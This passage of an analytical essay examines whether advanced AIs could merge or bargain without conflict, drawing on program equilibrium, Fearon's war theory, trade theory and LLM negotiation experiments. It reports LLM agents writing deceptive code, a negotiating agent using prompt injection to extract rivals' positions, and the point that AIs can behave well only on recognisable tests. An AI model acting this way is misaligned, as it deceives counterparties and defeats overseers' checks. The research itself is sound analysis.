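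Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such parties would agree to instead. Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at MIRI and Berkeley, asked which plans for a jointly owned machine are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. Each owner judges the plans by its own beliefs. If the machine has made observations o, it should choose the action that maximises

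w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(o) is the probability that owner 1's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that owner 1 would expect from the action given those observations. The terms for owner 2 are defined the same way. The machine evaluates each owner's interests using that owner's beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the interests of whichever owner predicted its observations better. If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

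Critch's example is a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot starts with equal weights and the cake looks red, giving Alice all of it scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 9 for Alice's half and 1 for Bob's, a total of 10. So Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red, and Bob gets it if it looks green. Beforehand, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from a guaranteed half. Critch proved that any machine with fixed weights would be worse than this one for at least one of them.

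The same rule removes Dai's second problem. A successor built this way would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, expect 2.7 from each attempt, and try both. If the first combination opened the safe, the weight of the AI that proposed it would rise at least ninefold relative to the other's.

These factors multiply with each observation. After three observations that one party thought 90% likely and the other 10% likely, equal starting weights become 729 to 1. An AI could merge on even terms and soon have almost no say. Nobody would have cheated it, since it would have lost bets it was glad to make. But much of the gain that attracts the parties to such a merger is imaginary. Alice and Bob each expect 27, for a total of 54, but whatever colour the robot sees, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake would have given them 40 in total.

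The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. This is a strong assumption, and Critch calls it critical. If an AI learned that an equally capable AI was 90% sure of a different combination, it would have good reason to doubt its own guess. If both AIs revised their guesses, they would have less left to bet on.

Critch lists several other gaps in the framework. The formula allows a machine that serves only one owner, since that too is Pareto optimal, so the parties need a further rule to ensure that each does better than it would without a deal. When many compromises score equally, as the possible coins do at the tipping point between paperclips and staples, the weights don't determine which to choose. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that a single compromise scores best. He considers it harder to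 get the parties to report their beliefs and goals honestly when lying could win them more weight.

Dai knew of Critch's result in 2019 and didn't think it weakened his argument. He replied that if merging is possible, AIs will come to use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, so that two agents of a certain kind merge into another agent of that kind. He suspected that updateless decision theory might already qualify, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. An agent that follows this theory picks the plan that looks best given its original beliefs and sticks to it, whatever it later observes. Critch's proof gives the suggestion some support. It treats the merged machine as a single agent that doesn't know which owner's beliefs and values are correct, and the best plan for that agent is also Pareto optimal for the owners. Neither Critch's theorem nor Dai's reply addresses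 logical uncertainty.

So two AIs with well-defined goals could probably specify a successor that both would accept, although it might immediately take a gamble that sacrifices one party's interests. Whether they could agree on a particular specification depends on bargaining.

### Whether there is anything to merge

All of this assumes that each AI has a utility function that someone can find. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post doubted this, arguing that even if an advanced AI acts as though it were maximising something, the function may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down.

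Dai answered that he had expected this objection and had mentioned merged utility functions only as an example. The AIs might not need to write anything down. They could find the parts of the two networks that encode each AI's values, leave them unchanged, and train a successor to maximise a weighted average of their outputs. He conceded that they would probably still have to look inside the networks to settle the weights, because the two networks' outputs have no common scale, which is the multiply-by-ten problem again.

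The parts that encode values might also be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can isolate them. Dai asked why, in that case, there wouldn't be other AIs, nearly as intelligent, whose values are easy to separate. Those AIs could merge, so they would coordinate better and outcompete the entangled ones.

The original claim was that advanced AIs will be able to merge. This answer changes it to the claim that AIs which can merge will eventually win, provided that somebody builds them, that having separable values reduces their ability only slightly, and that the gains from merging outweigh that loss. Dai offered no evidence on the size of the loss. The most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks whose developers did not give them a separate component for values, so the objection applies to the AIs that exist. It is weaker against AIs that other AIs might design for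 merging some years later.

Another commenter expected designed minds to have much more comprehensible internals than evolved ones. The commenter argued that a person shown a perfect average of their own or their tribe's wishes and an opponent's couldn't recognise their half, and would be inclined to reject a fair deal. One person might not even hold all of that half, since human values seem to be somewhat distributed between people. But people train today's networks without designing their internals, so an AI trained this way might have the same trouble.

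### Programs that read each other

Once the successor exists, each party has to know what the successor will do. The theory of how one program can check another comes mostly from work on the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had the players submit programs instead of moves. Each program reads the other's code and then makes its player's move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

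The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Two players who submit it get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the players meet once and no court enforces an agreement. But it is also fragile, because a stray comment in one copy of the code makes the programs defect against each other even though it doesn't affect how the code runs, as Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

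In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for a more robust way for programs to cooperate. The paper came out of a MIRI workshop, and Yudkowsky was one of the participants who co-wrote it. Their programs read each other's code and try to prove theorems about it. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The opponent's code can be completely different from FairBot's.

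It is hard to see at first what FairBot does when it meets another FairBot. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, and the second cooperates only if it can prove that the first will, and so on without end. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the answer in a few lines:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. FairBot's proof system can itself prove this conditional, because it follows from FairBot's code.
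3. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 covers any statement for which the system can prove "if this is provable, then it is true". The system can then prove the statement itself.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The third step is the strange one, because it means that a prediction of cooperation can be enough to make itself come true.

These programs had unlimited time and memory, so nobody could ever run them. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that give up after checking every possible proof up to a certain length. One is a wary program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Another is a trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two wary programs cooperate with each other and two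 trusting ones defect, which is the opposite of what most people expect.

Two wary programs cooperate if they have enough room for long proofs, for the same reason that two FairBots do. When Critch and colleagues presented this case to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

Two trusting programs defect against each other, even though neither would ever exploit an opponent that cooperates. If a short enough proof existed that they would defect, they would find it and defect, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. They defect only if they can search through long enough proofs, so a better understanding of each other makes agents built like this stop cooperating. A trusting program limited to proofs of ten characters can't establish that an opponent whose entire code is "defect"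 will defect, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that a wary program would exploit a trusting one, but couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it for a fully specified proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other, and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they play each other. The wary program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

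With that result, the payoffs to a player who has to choose between the programs are complete:

| Player's program | Against the wary program | Against the trusting program |
|---|---|---|
| Wary | 2 | 3 |
| Trusting | −1 | 0 |

The wary program does better against either opponent, and if both players choose it, each gets 2. Readable code therefore removes the dilemma for players who have only these two programs. This is close to the best result for those who expect coordination to be easy.

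Results for larger collections of programs are more mixed but still encouraging. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which any program that earned more than the average became more common. With eight programs, every starting population they tried ended in full cooperation. With ten, 97.5% did. But although reading each other's code lets agents cooperate, it doesn't guarantee that they will. Permanent defection was also a stable outcome of the eight-program game, as was a mixture in which the players cooperated with each other 11 times out of 18.

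The analysis is also hard even for the people who invented it. Critch and colleagues gave readers an "easy" exercise about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would make the opponent defect. They wrote that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this answer is wrong. Because the opponent never defects, the statement the program tries to prove is true exactly when the program itself defects. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the program defects. For certain other pairs of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length has failed.

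A small change in the wording of a conditional promise can reverse what two agents do, and three specialists missed one such reversal in an exercise they thought easy. Superintelligent AIs may find all this trivial, but two AIs drafting the code of a successor that will own everything they have would still want to search hard for such mistakes, and the search would use resources.

A program that searches for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If it is given the right proof at the start, it only has to check it, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. AIs that want their partners to trust them would presumably send the proof along with the code.

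That works only if there is a proof to send. The wary program cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, so it defects against an honest opponent with tangled code just as it would against a cheat. Nobody today knows how to prove that a large neural network will keep a promise in every situation, so two present-day models that strictly followed the wary rule would defect against each other.

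### What language models make of readable code

A language model can also read code as a programmer does, without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well this works in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed comments and replaced revealing names so that the models had to follow the logic. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct. It still got 84.2% when the researchers also scrambled all the remaining names in the code.

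These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the question was much easier than the one merging AIs face. The programs were short, the opponent was fixed and harmless, and none of the 239 authors was trying to fool the model about what the program would do.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Before writing a new program, each copy could read its opponent's last one. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anybody, and others to use deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified what the programs were doing. The copies told to use deception attempted exploitation most often, and were the only ones that often wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead the reader.

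The deceptive programs didn't outscore their opponents by much. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate which kinds of agent would spread through a population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could persist, and so could a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain score-maximisers displaced every other kind of agent. As the rounds went on, the programs read their opponents' code less and relied on how the opponent had behaved so far, as people do when they have no access to each other's minds.

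The test is small and covers only two-player games. It gives no sign that readable code makes language models cooperate automatically, and some sign that the code gives them something new to manipulate. The 2026 experiments by Duclaux and colleagues don't add to this evidence, because their players were fixed programs, not language models.

### Showing the wrong code

Both lines of research mostly assume that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. In the discussion of Hanson's doubts about Dai's post, one commenter listed things AIs could do that humans can't, such as exposing their source code and an error-free memory. Another replied that an AI might choose which code to show based on what it wants the other AI to do. This commenter added that an AI that trusts whatever code it is shown is easy to exploit, and that one that always shows its true code may be too.

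Duclaux and colleagues make this objection precise. They assume that each player can always replace its program with another that looks identical to the opponent but makes a different move. They prove that the stable outcomes, leaving aside those where players pick programs at random, are then the same as if nobody could read any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Making a cooperative program readable doesn't help its owner, because the opponent can't distinguish it from a lookalike that defects.

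The same theorem limits tests of an AI's behaviour. If one party checks the other only on a set of test cases, the other can behave well on those and do as it likes elsewhere. Tests deter cheating only when the AI can't tell them apart from real situations.

The results for partial transparency are more encouraging, since they show that imperfect inspection can support some cooperation. When each program had only partial information about which of the eight programs it faced, more information allowed more cooperation to last, except in a few narrow ranges where information was scarce. But the wary program loses its best feature under partial information, because an opponent that resembles a cooperator can now exploit it.

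In Dai's merger, unlike a deal between two existing AIs, the parties build the successor together in a place both can watch, so neither can swap it for a lookalike. This is the best reason to think that a merger is easier to verify than an ordinary promise. It doesn't solve the problem of tangled code, because two AIs could watch every step of a neural network's training and still not know what the network would do in a situation that training never covered. Yudkowsky's example of the hidden blueprint assumes that a superhuman checker can spot what another superintelligence has concealed in a design. Between two equally capable AIs, it's unclear whether hiding something or finding it would be easier.

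### Handing over the assets

The successor is powerless until the originals transfer their assets to it, and each would prefer the other to go first. One defender of merging proposed designing the successor so that its behavior depends on which originals have transferred their assets. If only one has, the successor acts exactly as that original would have acted. It carries out the agreed compromise only once both have transferred. An AI that transfers first then loses nothing, since its assets go to an agent that acts just as it would have.

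This is clever, and it prevents the most obvious way to cheat. But the successor must contain a faithful version of each original's goals and judgement as well as the compromise between them, so each party has more to check. The successor must also be able to tell whether a transfer is complete. A second defender preferred to transfer resources in small steps, in a process designed so that any deviation would help the other side.

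A sceptical participant in that exchange said that in his business experience, almost every deal involved some cheating, by a new method each time. He pointed out that one of the originals might not shut down in the last step of the plan, when both are supposed to. The defender answered that an AI could devise a very secure process and that people didn't have to work it out themselves. That may be true, but it assumes the ability that the argument was meant to establish, and AIs could use the same intelligence to devise new ways to cheat.

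Merging is also harder if the AIs' hardware is far apart, because neither can watch everything at once, and moving assets to a shared site takes time and may be impractical. Both AIs can inspect the successor, but because software is easy to copy, each also has to know that the other has not hidden a working copy of itself, with some resources, before it can be sure the merger is final.

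## Bargaining with private information and no outside enforcer

Two AIs that want to merge still have to agree on the weight w, or on the bias of the coin that decides whose goal survives. Neither will accept terms worse than what it expects from a fight. AIs that stay separate face the same problem whenever they want the same chips, land or energy. In either case, they may fail to agree because one knows something the other doesn't, or because nobody can make them keep the terms.

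### Why rational states go to war

Political scientists have long studied this problem because states also bargain under the threat of force with no court above them. Both sides in a war would have done better to agree to its eventual settlement at the start and avoid the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from doing that.

Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as fractions of the prize. A expects p − c₁ from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c₂. Any peaceful split that gives A a share between

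p − c₁ and p + c₂

is better for both. If A wins with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, this bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so the cheaper a war is, the fewer deals beat it. If AIs could fight mostly by hacking each other, with little damage to either, they would have less room for agreement than states with armies do.

Fearon argued that most of the popular explanations of war fail because they don't show why the two sides can't find a split within this range. He thought three explanations could work in principle. The sides may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the thing they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

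Private information can block a deal. Suppose A has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 0.9, so it wants at least 0.8 of the prize. B still thinks A's chance is 0.6 and won't concede more than 0.7, so no split satisfies both. If B knew about the weapon, it would rather give A any share short of the whole prize than fight, and they could easily settle.

A could tell B about the weapon, but an unarmed A would say the same thing to get better terms, so B learns nothing. If B offers slightly more than 0.8, A accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and B keeps about 0.2. If B offers slightly more than 0.5, an unarmed A accepts and B keeps almost 0.5, but an armed A fights and leaves B with an expected 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The low offer is better for B if it thinks A is less than 60% likely to be armed. A rational B may therefore accept a large risk of war to avoid conceding too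 much to an unarmed A.

Fearon illustrated this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about that army, and states rarely reveal their war plans, because an enemy who knows a plan can prepare for it.

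A side can make its claims more believable by doing something a bluffer would be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops. But the signals that best separate determined sides from bluffers often work because they create a real risk of war.

Fearon's model shows that two sides may fight even if both know who would win, contrary to what one commenter on Dai's 2019 post had suggested. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A can demand a share just under 0.7, which B will accept either way, or just under 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand is better for A if it thinks high costs are more likely than low ones. But two AIs that agreed on the odds and could bind themselves to always settle at them would never fight over hidden costs, because a share of 0.6 for A is better than war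 for both sides whatever their costs are. Without that commitment, they could still fight if one of them held out for more.

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations. Side payments can make almost anything divisible, and the parties can also take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families. Indivisible stakes might be a bigger problem for AIs than for states, because an AI's goal could be all or nothing. The paperclip and staple AIs described earlier each need 60% of the universe, so no division suits both. They could still use a lottery if the loser accepts the result.

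### Promises the stronger side won't keep

In the forum example of the ten-sided die, B's overall chance of being conquered rises from 0.9 to 0.99 if A attacks after losing the roll. A war costs each side $1 trillion, so A gains from attacking after a loss if 0.9 times the value of conquering B exceeds that amount. A therefore keeps its word only if B is worth less than about $1.1 trillion to it. If B is worth $10 trillion, A would have to put up a bond of at least $8 trillion, held by somebody it couldn't rob.

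B would rather fight than surrender only if its independence is worth more than $10 trillion to it. If it is, the die is worth exactly a tenth as much to B as an ordinary war, because nine times in ten B surrenders without a fight, and otherwise it gets the war anyway. B is therefore right to refuse the die, even though an honest lottery would save both sides the whole cost of the war.

Fearon argued that preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks a rising one, also come from an inability to commit. This explanation seems especially relevant to AIs, whose relative strength could change within months. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a resource that yields 1 a year for two years, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. If they fight this year, B wins with probability 0.7, and the winner keeps the resource for both years. Next year A will have an upgrade and would win with probability 0.9.

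If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most 1.2, made up of all of this year's yield and 0.2 of next year's, because by then A would rather fight than accept less than 0.8. So B attacks, which leaves A with an expected 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes only 0.6 of next year's yield and B gets everything else, a total of 1.4. But A can't make B believe that it will settle for 0.6 next year, when it could get 0.8 by force. Neither side has private information in this example, so sharing information wouldn't help.

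Fearon also blamed the same problem for wars in which striking first gives an advantage and for some wars over strategic territory. Such territory strengthens whoever holds it, so a side that gives some up has to worry about the next demand. Computing power would presumably work the same way for AIs. An AI that handed over chips to keep the peace would be weaker when the other AI demanded more.

For agents to avoid war, peace also has to use fewer resources than fighting. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add "costs of peace" to Fearon's three explanations for war. If two AIs each had to use 0.02 of the prize every year to deter and inspect each other, ten years of peace would use up as much as a single war that took 0.2 from each. An AI with a long planning horizon might prefer to fight immediately.

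### What hidden values cost in trade

In ordinary trade, economists can calculate the loss from private information. A seller values an item at c and a buyer values it at v, and each knows only its own value. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two values are independent and could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, no trading procedure can do all four of these things:

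- make honesty each side's best strategy, given that the other is honest;
- leave each side willing to take part once it knows its own value;
- run without money from outside;
- produce a trade exactly when v is greater than c.

A buyer has no reason to lie about its value if the price it pays doesn't depend on what it reports, and the same is true of a seller and the price it receives. So a procedure could charge the buyer the seller's value, c, and pay the seller the buyer's value, v. Both would then report honestly, and they would trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. But the procedure would collect c and pay out v, so each trade would need an outside subsidy of v − c, which is the whole gain from that trade.

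In the standard textbook case, each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the two could see each other's values, they would gain 1/6 on average. The best procedure without a subsidy lets them trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Writing d for the difference v − c, their average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64

or about 84% of the possible gain.

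The two sides can trade by each submitting a sealed offer and splitting the difference if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a buyer who might trade bids ⅔v + 1/12 and a seller who might trade asks ⅔c + 1/4, where v and c are what the item is worth to the buyer and the seller. If the item is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.5 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.45 and the buyer bids about 0.42. They miss a gain of 0.2 because each was trying to get a better price. Buyers and sellers who bargain this way miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only 16% of the possible gains.

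This is a moderate loss, and it falls even on parties who calculate perfectly, so greater intelligence alone wouldn't remove it. The theorem therefore counts against almost frictionless coordination, but it is compatible with AIs coordinating with much less friction than people do. It also covers a case where failing to agree only means missing a trade. When the alternative is a fight, each failed bargain also destroys something.

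AIs might escape some of the theorem's assumptions. If they signed a contract before either learned its own value, existing procedures would let them expect to share the full 1/6. They would then have to stay in the contract after learning their values, even if one wanted to leave. Their values might also be related, as the costs of two AIs using the same kind of hardware would be, and a procedure could then use one side's report to check the other's. The most important assumption for AIs is that a party can claim a value but can't prove it. An AI that could open its memory for inspection might be able to prove its value.

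### When capable AIs would still fight

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked when AIs with general abilities at or above human level (AGIs) would fail to avoid conflict without special efforts to prevent it. In their introduction, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, they give two conditions, at least one of which must hold for such conflict to occur. Under the first, "Conflict isn't Costly", there is no outcome that all the AGIs involved would prefer to fighting, although the fighting may well destroy things that people value.

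Fearon's bargaining range disappears if each AI resents the other's gains strongly enough. Suppose each AI values what it ends up with minus s times what the other ends up with. In the earlier example, where A wins with probability 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, an s of 0.5 narrows the range from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. When s reaches 1, the range shrinks to the single point 0.6. Above 1, there is no split that both prefer to war, because each gives more weight to the other's losses than to its own. An AI trained mainly to beat its rivals might learn something like this attitude. AIs that simply want different things seem unlikely to resent each other this much, since a fight would waste resources that both could use.

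The second condition, "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", is that AGIs able to fight a war that would harm them would not also be able to avoid it. This is more plausible, because the two abilities are different. An AI could damage a rival's data centres without being able to prove anything about its own strength or intentions. To prove such things, it would need a method that both sides trust for inspecting its internals and confirming that the inspected system is the one in charge. If AIs gain the power to harm each other before they have such methods, a period of danger follows even if later AIs can settle everything peacefully. The condition also covers cases like A's upgrade in the example above, where the sides can see everything but can't bind their future selves.

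People who expect frictionless coordination would therefore need to show that AIs will learn to inspect each other and keep promises no later than they learn to fight. Dai's point that competition favours AIs that coordinate well gives some reason to expect these abilities eventually, but little reason to expect them that early.

### Sharing secrets only with those who share theirs

One reply is that smart agents would tell each other what they know and prove it. There is a good argument for this if proof is possible. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and only A knows which. If A says nothing, B assumes the average, 0.7. An A at 0.8 or 0.9 would rather prove its strength than be taken for a 0.7. B then knows that a silent A is at 0.7 or below, with an average of 0.6, so an A at 0.7 also proves its strength. By the same reasoning, so does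 an A at 0.6. Only an A at 0.5 stays silent, and B can infer its strength from that.

Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several ways it can fail. Proof may be hard to produce, or B may be unsure whether A can prove anything, in which case silence no longer reveals weakness. Unravelling can also fail when proof is easy to produce and everybody knows it is available, because proving one fact may reveal another.

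They adapt an example about two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 makes a single offer to divide some territory, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 2's army may be weak or strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 doesn't know which. Attacking the wrong place would hurt country 1 more than attacking the right one would help it, so it attacks neither while both are equally likely. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also find the weak point. If a strong country 2 let them in, country 1 would offer it only about what it expects to get from fighting, since country 1 makes the only offer, and would then attack the weak point too. So a strong country 2 refuses inspection, and if country 1 thinks strength is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and they fight.

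An AI that proved its strength by letting the other side read its memory would run the same risk, perhaps in a worse form, because the memory might also contain its passwords, plans and the flaws in its defences. The argument that smart agents would share what they know holds only if they can share some of it without revealing the rest, or can stop the other side from using it against them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton studied the second possibility. In their model, each party commits to a rule that depends on the other parties' rules. Under this rule, a party reveals its private information only to those whose rules will do the same and then carry out an agreed plan. In the example, country 2 reveals its information only if country 1 has committed to making a fair offer and not exploiting the weak point. A party with any other rule gets no information and is punished. In an earlier design by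 other economists, parties disclosed information unconditionally, which left them open to exploitation when they tried to punish a cheat.

They prove that under these assumptions, a stable arrangement can give the parties any feasible set of payoffs in which each party, given its own private information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others joined forces against it. Some of these arrangements waste nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply because the parties prove what they know, so nobody needs an incentive to report it honestly.

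This theorem is the best theoretical case that AIs could bargain without loss, but it doesn't show that they would. It covers every payoff that meets its condition, so two AIs could settle on a wasteful plan as well as an efficient one. If they committed themselves to different plans, each would treat the other as a cheat and withhold its information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a program that follows such a rule, extending earlier work on program equilibrium. A program that runs its opponent's program to see what it will do can go on forever if the opponent does the same. Theirs stops the regress by occasionally cooperating without checking, with a small probability ε, at moments fixed by a random signal that all the programs share. A cheat can exploit those moments, but it gains at most

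(1 − ε)⁻² − 1

times the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, that is about 2%. Unlike a rule that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the program can also cooperate with differently written programs that would cooperate with it.

In practice, each AI would have to show that the code it reveals is the code that governs its behaviour, which is the lookalike problem that limits open-source cooperation generally. A new difficulty is that an opponent that can read an AI's code may find the private information in it before the AI has agreed to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules. They also suggest putting copies of the AIs in a sealed box where they can inspect each other fully. The copies report only what the rules permit, and the box deletes everything inside it if a copy tries to send out more. The AIs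 then have to trust the box, and whoever builds it might be able to cheat both of them.

They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems were this transparent at the time of writing, and present the model as an ideal to aim for. Independently trained neural networks may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate beforehand. The model also assumes that each party knows its own private information well enough to reveal it. The language models that misjudged their chances of solving software problems in Fradkin and Krishnan's auctions couldn't have disclosed their true abilities.

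### How language models bargain

Training an agent to negotiate good terms can make it less likely to reach an agreement at all. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent that had learned to negotiate by trial and error, without knowing what its partner wanted, failed to reach agreement with people more often than an agent that only imitated human negotiators.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with language models, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The first version of the paper covered about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the number in the published version at more than 180,000.

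The counts in the first version's appendix imply that about 68% of the chair negotiations and 69% of the others ended in a deal. In the lease and job negotiations, both sides could gain by giving way on different issues. Agents that reached a deal were good at finding these gains. The total value of a deal was around 4,300 points and typically varied by only about 2%. Most of the loss therefore came from pairs that walked away. If all those pairs could have reached an average deal, walking away lost about 31% of the possible gains.

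This figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of friction among advanced AIs, because GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models and some participants wrote odd instructions, including one who told an agent to "Be the worst negotiator possible". But the pattern fits Fearon's account better than the idea that AIs can't work out what a good deal looks like. When the agents agreed, they found good deals easily, and their losses came from holding out or giving up.

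Agents told to be warm reached agreement more often, but those told to be dominant got more from the deals they made. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told to win by ruthless tactics. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value.

The best overall agent closed deals in 81% of its negotiations. Its instructions made it analyse both sides' positions at length before negotiating, and included safeguards to stop opponents from seeing this analysis. Its success while guarding private information counts against the view that capable agents will share what they know.

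The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection: it hid commands in its messages that got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them whenever they proposed terms worse than the ones they had revealed. The agents it faced rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. Prompt injection removed the private information that prevents deals in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, but only on one side, and the informed agent used this advantage to take more of the gains.

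Differences in ability can have a similar effect without any trick. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. Agents also made deals they should have refused. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. Economic models assume that nobody accepts a deal worse than walking away, so they understate the losses from agents like this one.

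The much stronger models in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments still missed gains in their contracts, and buyers' agents revealed their principals' private spending policies without getting anything in return. Such unconditional disclosure leaves the disclosing party open to exploitation, so developers will want to train it out of agents that spend their customers' money. Agents that guard their secrets well will face the full losses from private information unless they can also learn to disclose conditionally.

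## Commitment races and rival ideas of a fair split

Disclosing secrets conditionally works only between agents that can bind themselves in advance. That ability would also prevent many of the wars that Fearon traced to promises the stronger side won't keep. If an AI could rewrite its own code so that it had to keep its word, it could bind itself in a way no state can. But it could also bind itself to carry out a threat, or to refuse anything less than most of the prize. If two AIs make such commitments against each other, they can end up in an unwanted fight that neither can call off.

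### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must either swerve or go straight. In this version, A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Two drivers who can talk beforehand could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each driver's expected payoff would then be 0. Nobody would have to enforce the result, because a driver who expects the other to go straight loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight.

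Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. By giving up the option to swerve, A makes swerving B's best reply and gets 1 for certain. But if B throws out its own wheel at the same moment, they crash and each gets −10.

Whether the gamble makes sense depends on what A believes about B. Suppose A must decide before seeing what B has done, and thinks B will commit with probability q. If A commits, it expects (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. If A waits, it loses 1 when B commits and expects 0 from the coin toss otherwise, so it expects −q. Committing is therefore better whenever q is below 0.1. If each driver thinks the other has a 5% chance of committing, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and crash.

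These drivers calculate correctly from mistaken beliefs about each other. Drivers who understood each other's reasoning could reach an equilibrium where each commits 10% of the time. They would crash in one game out of a hundred, and each would average 0.1 less than with the coin toss. So the ability to commit makes well-informed agents worse off in this game, but disaster becomes likely only when agents commit while badly informed.

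### Why agents would commit too early

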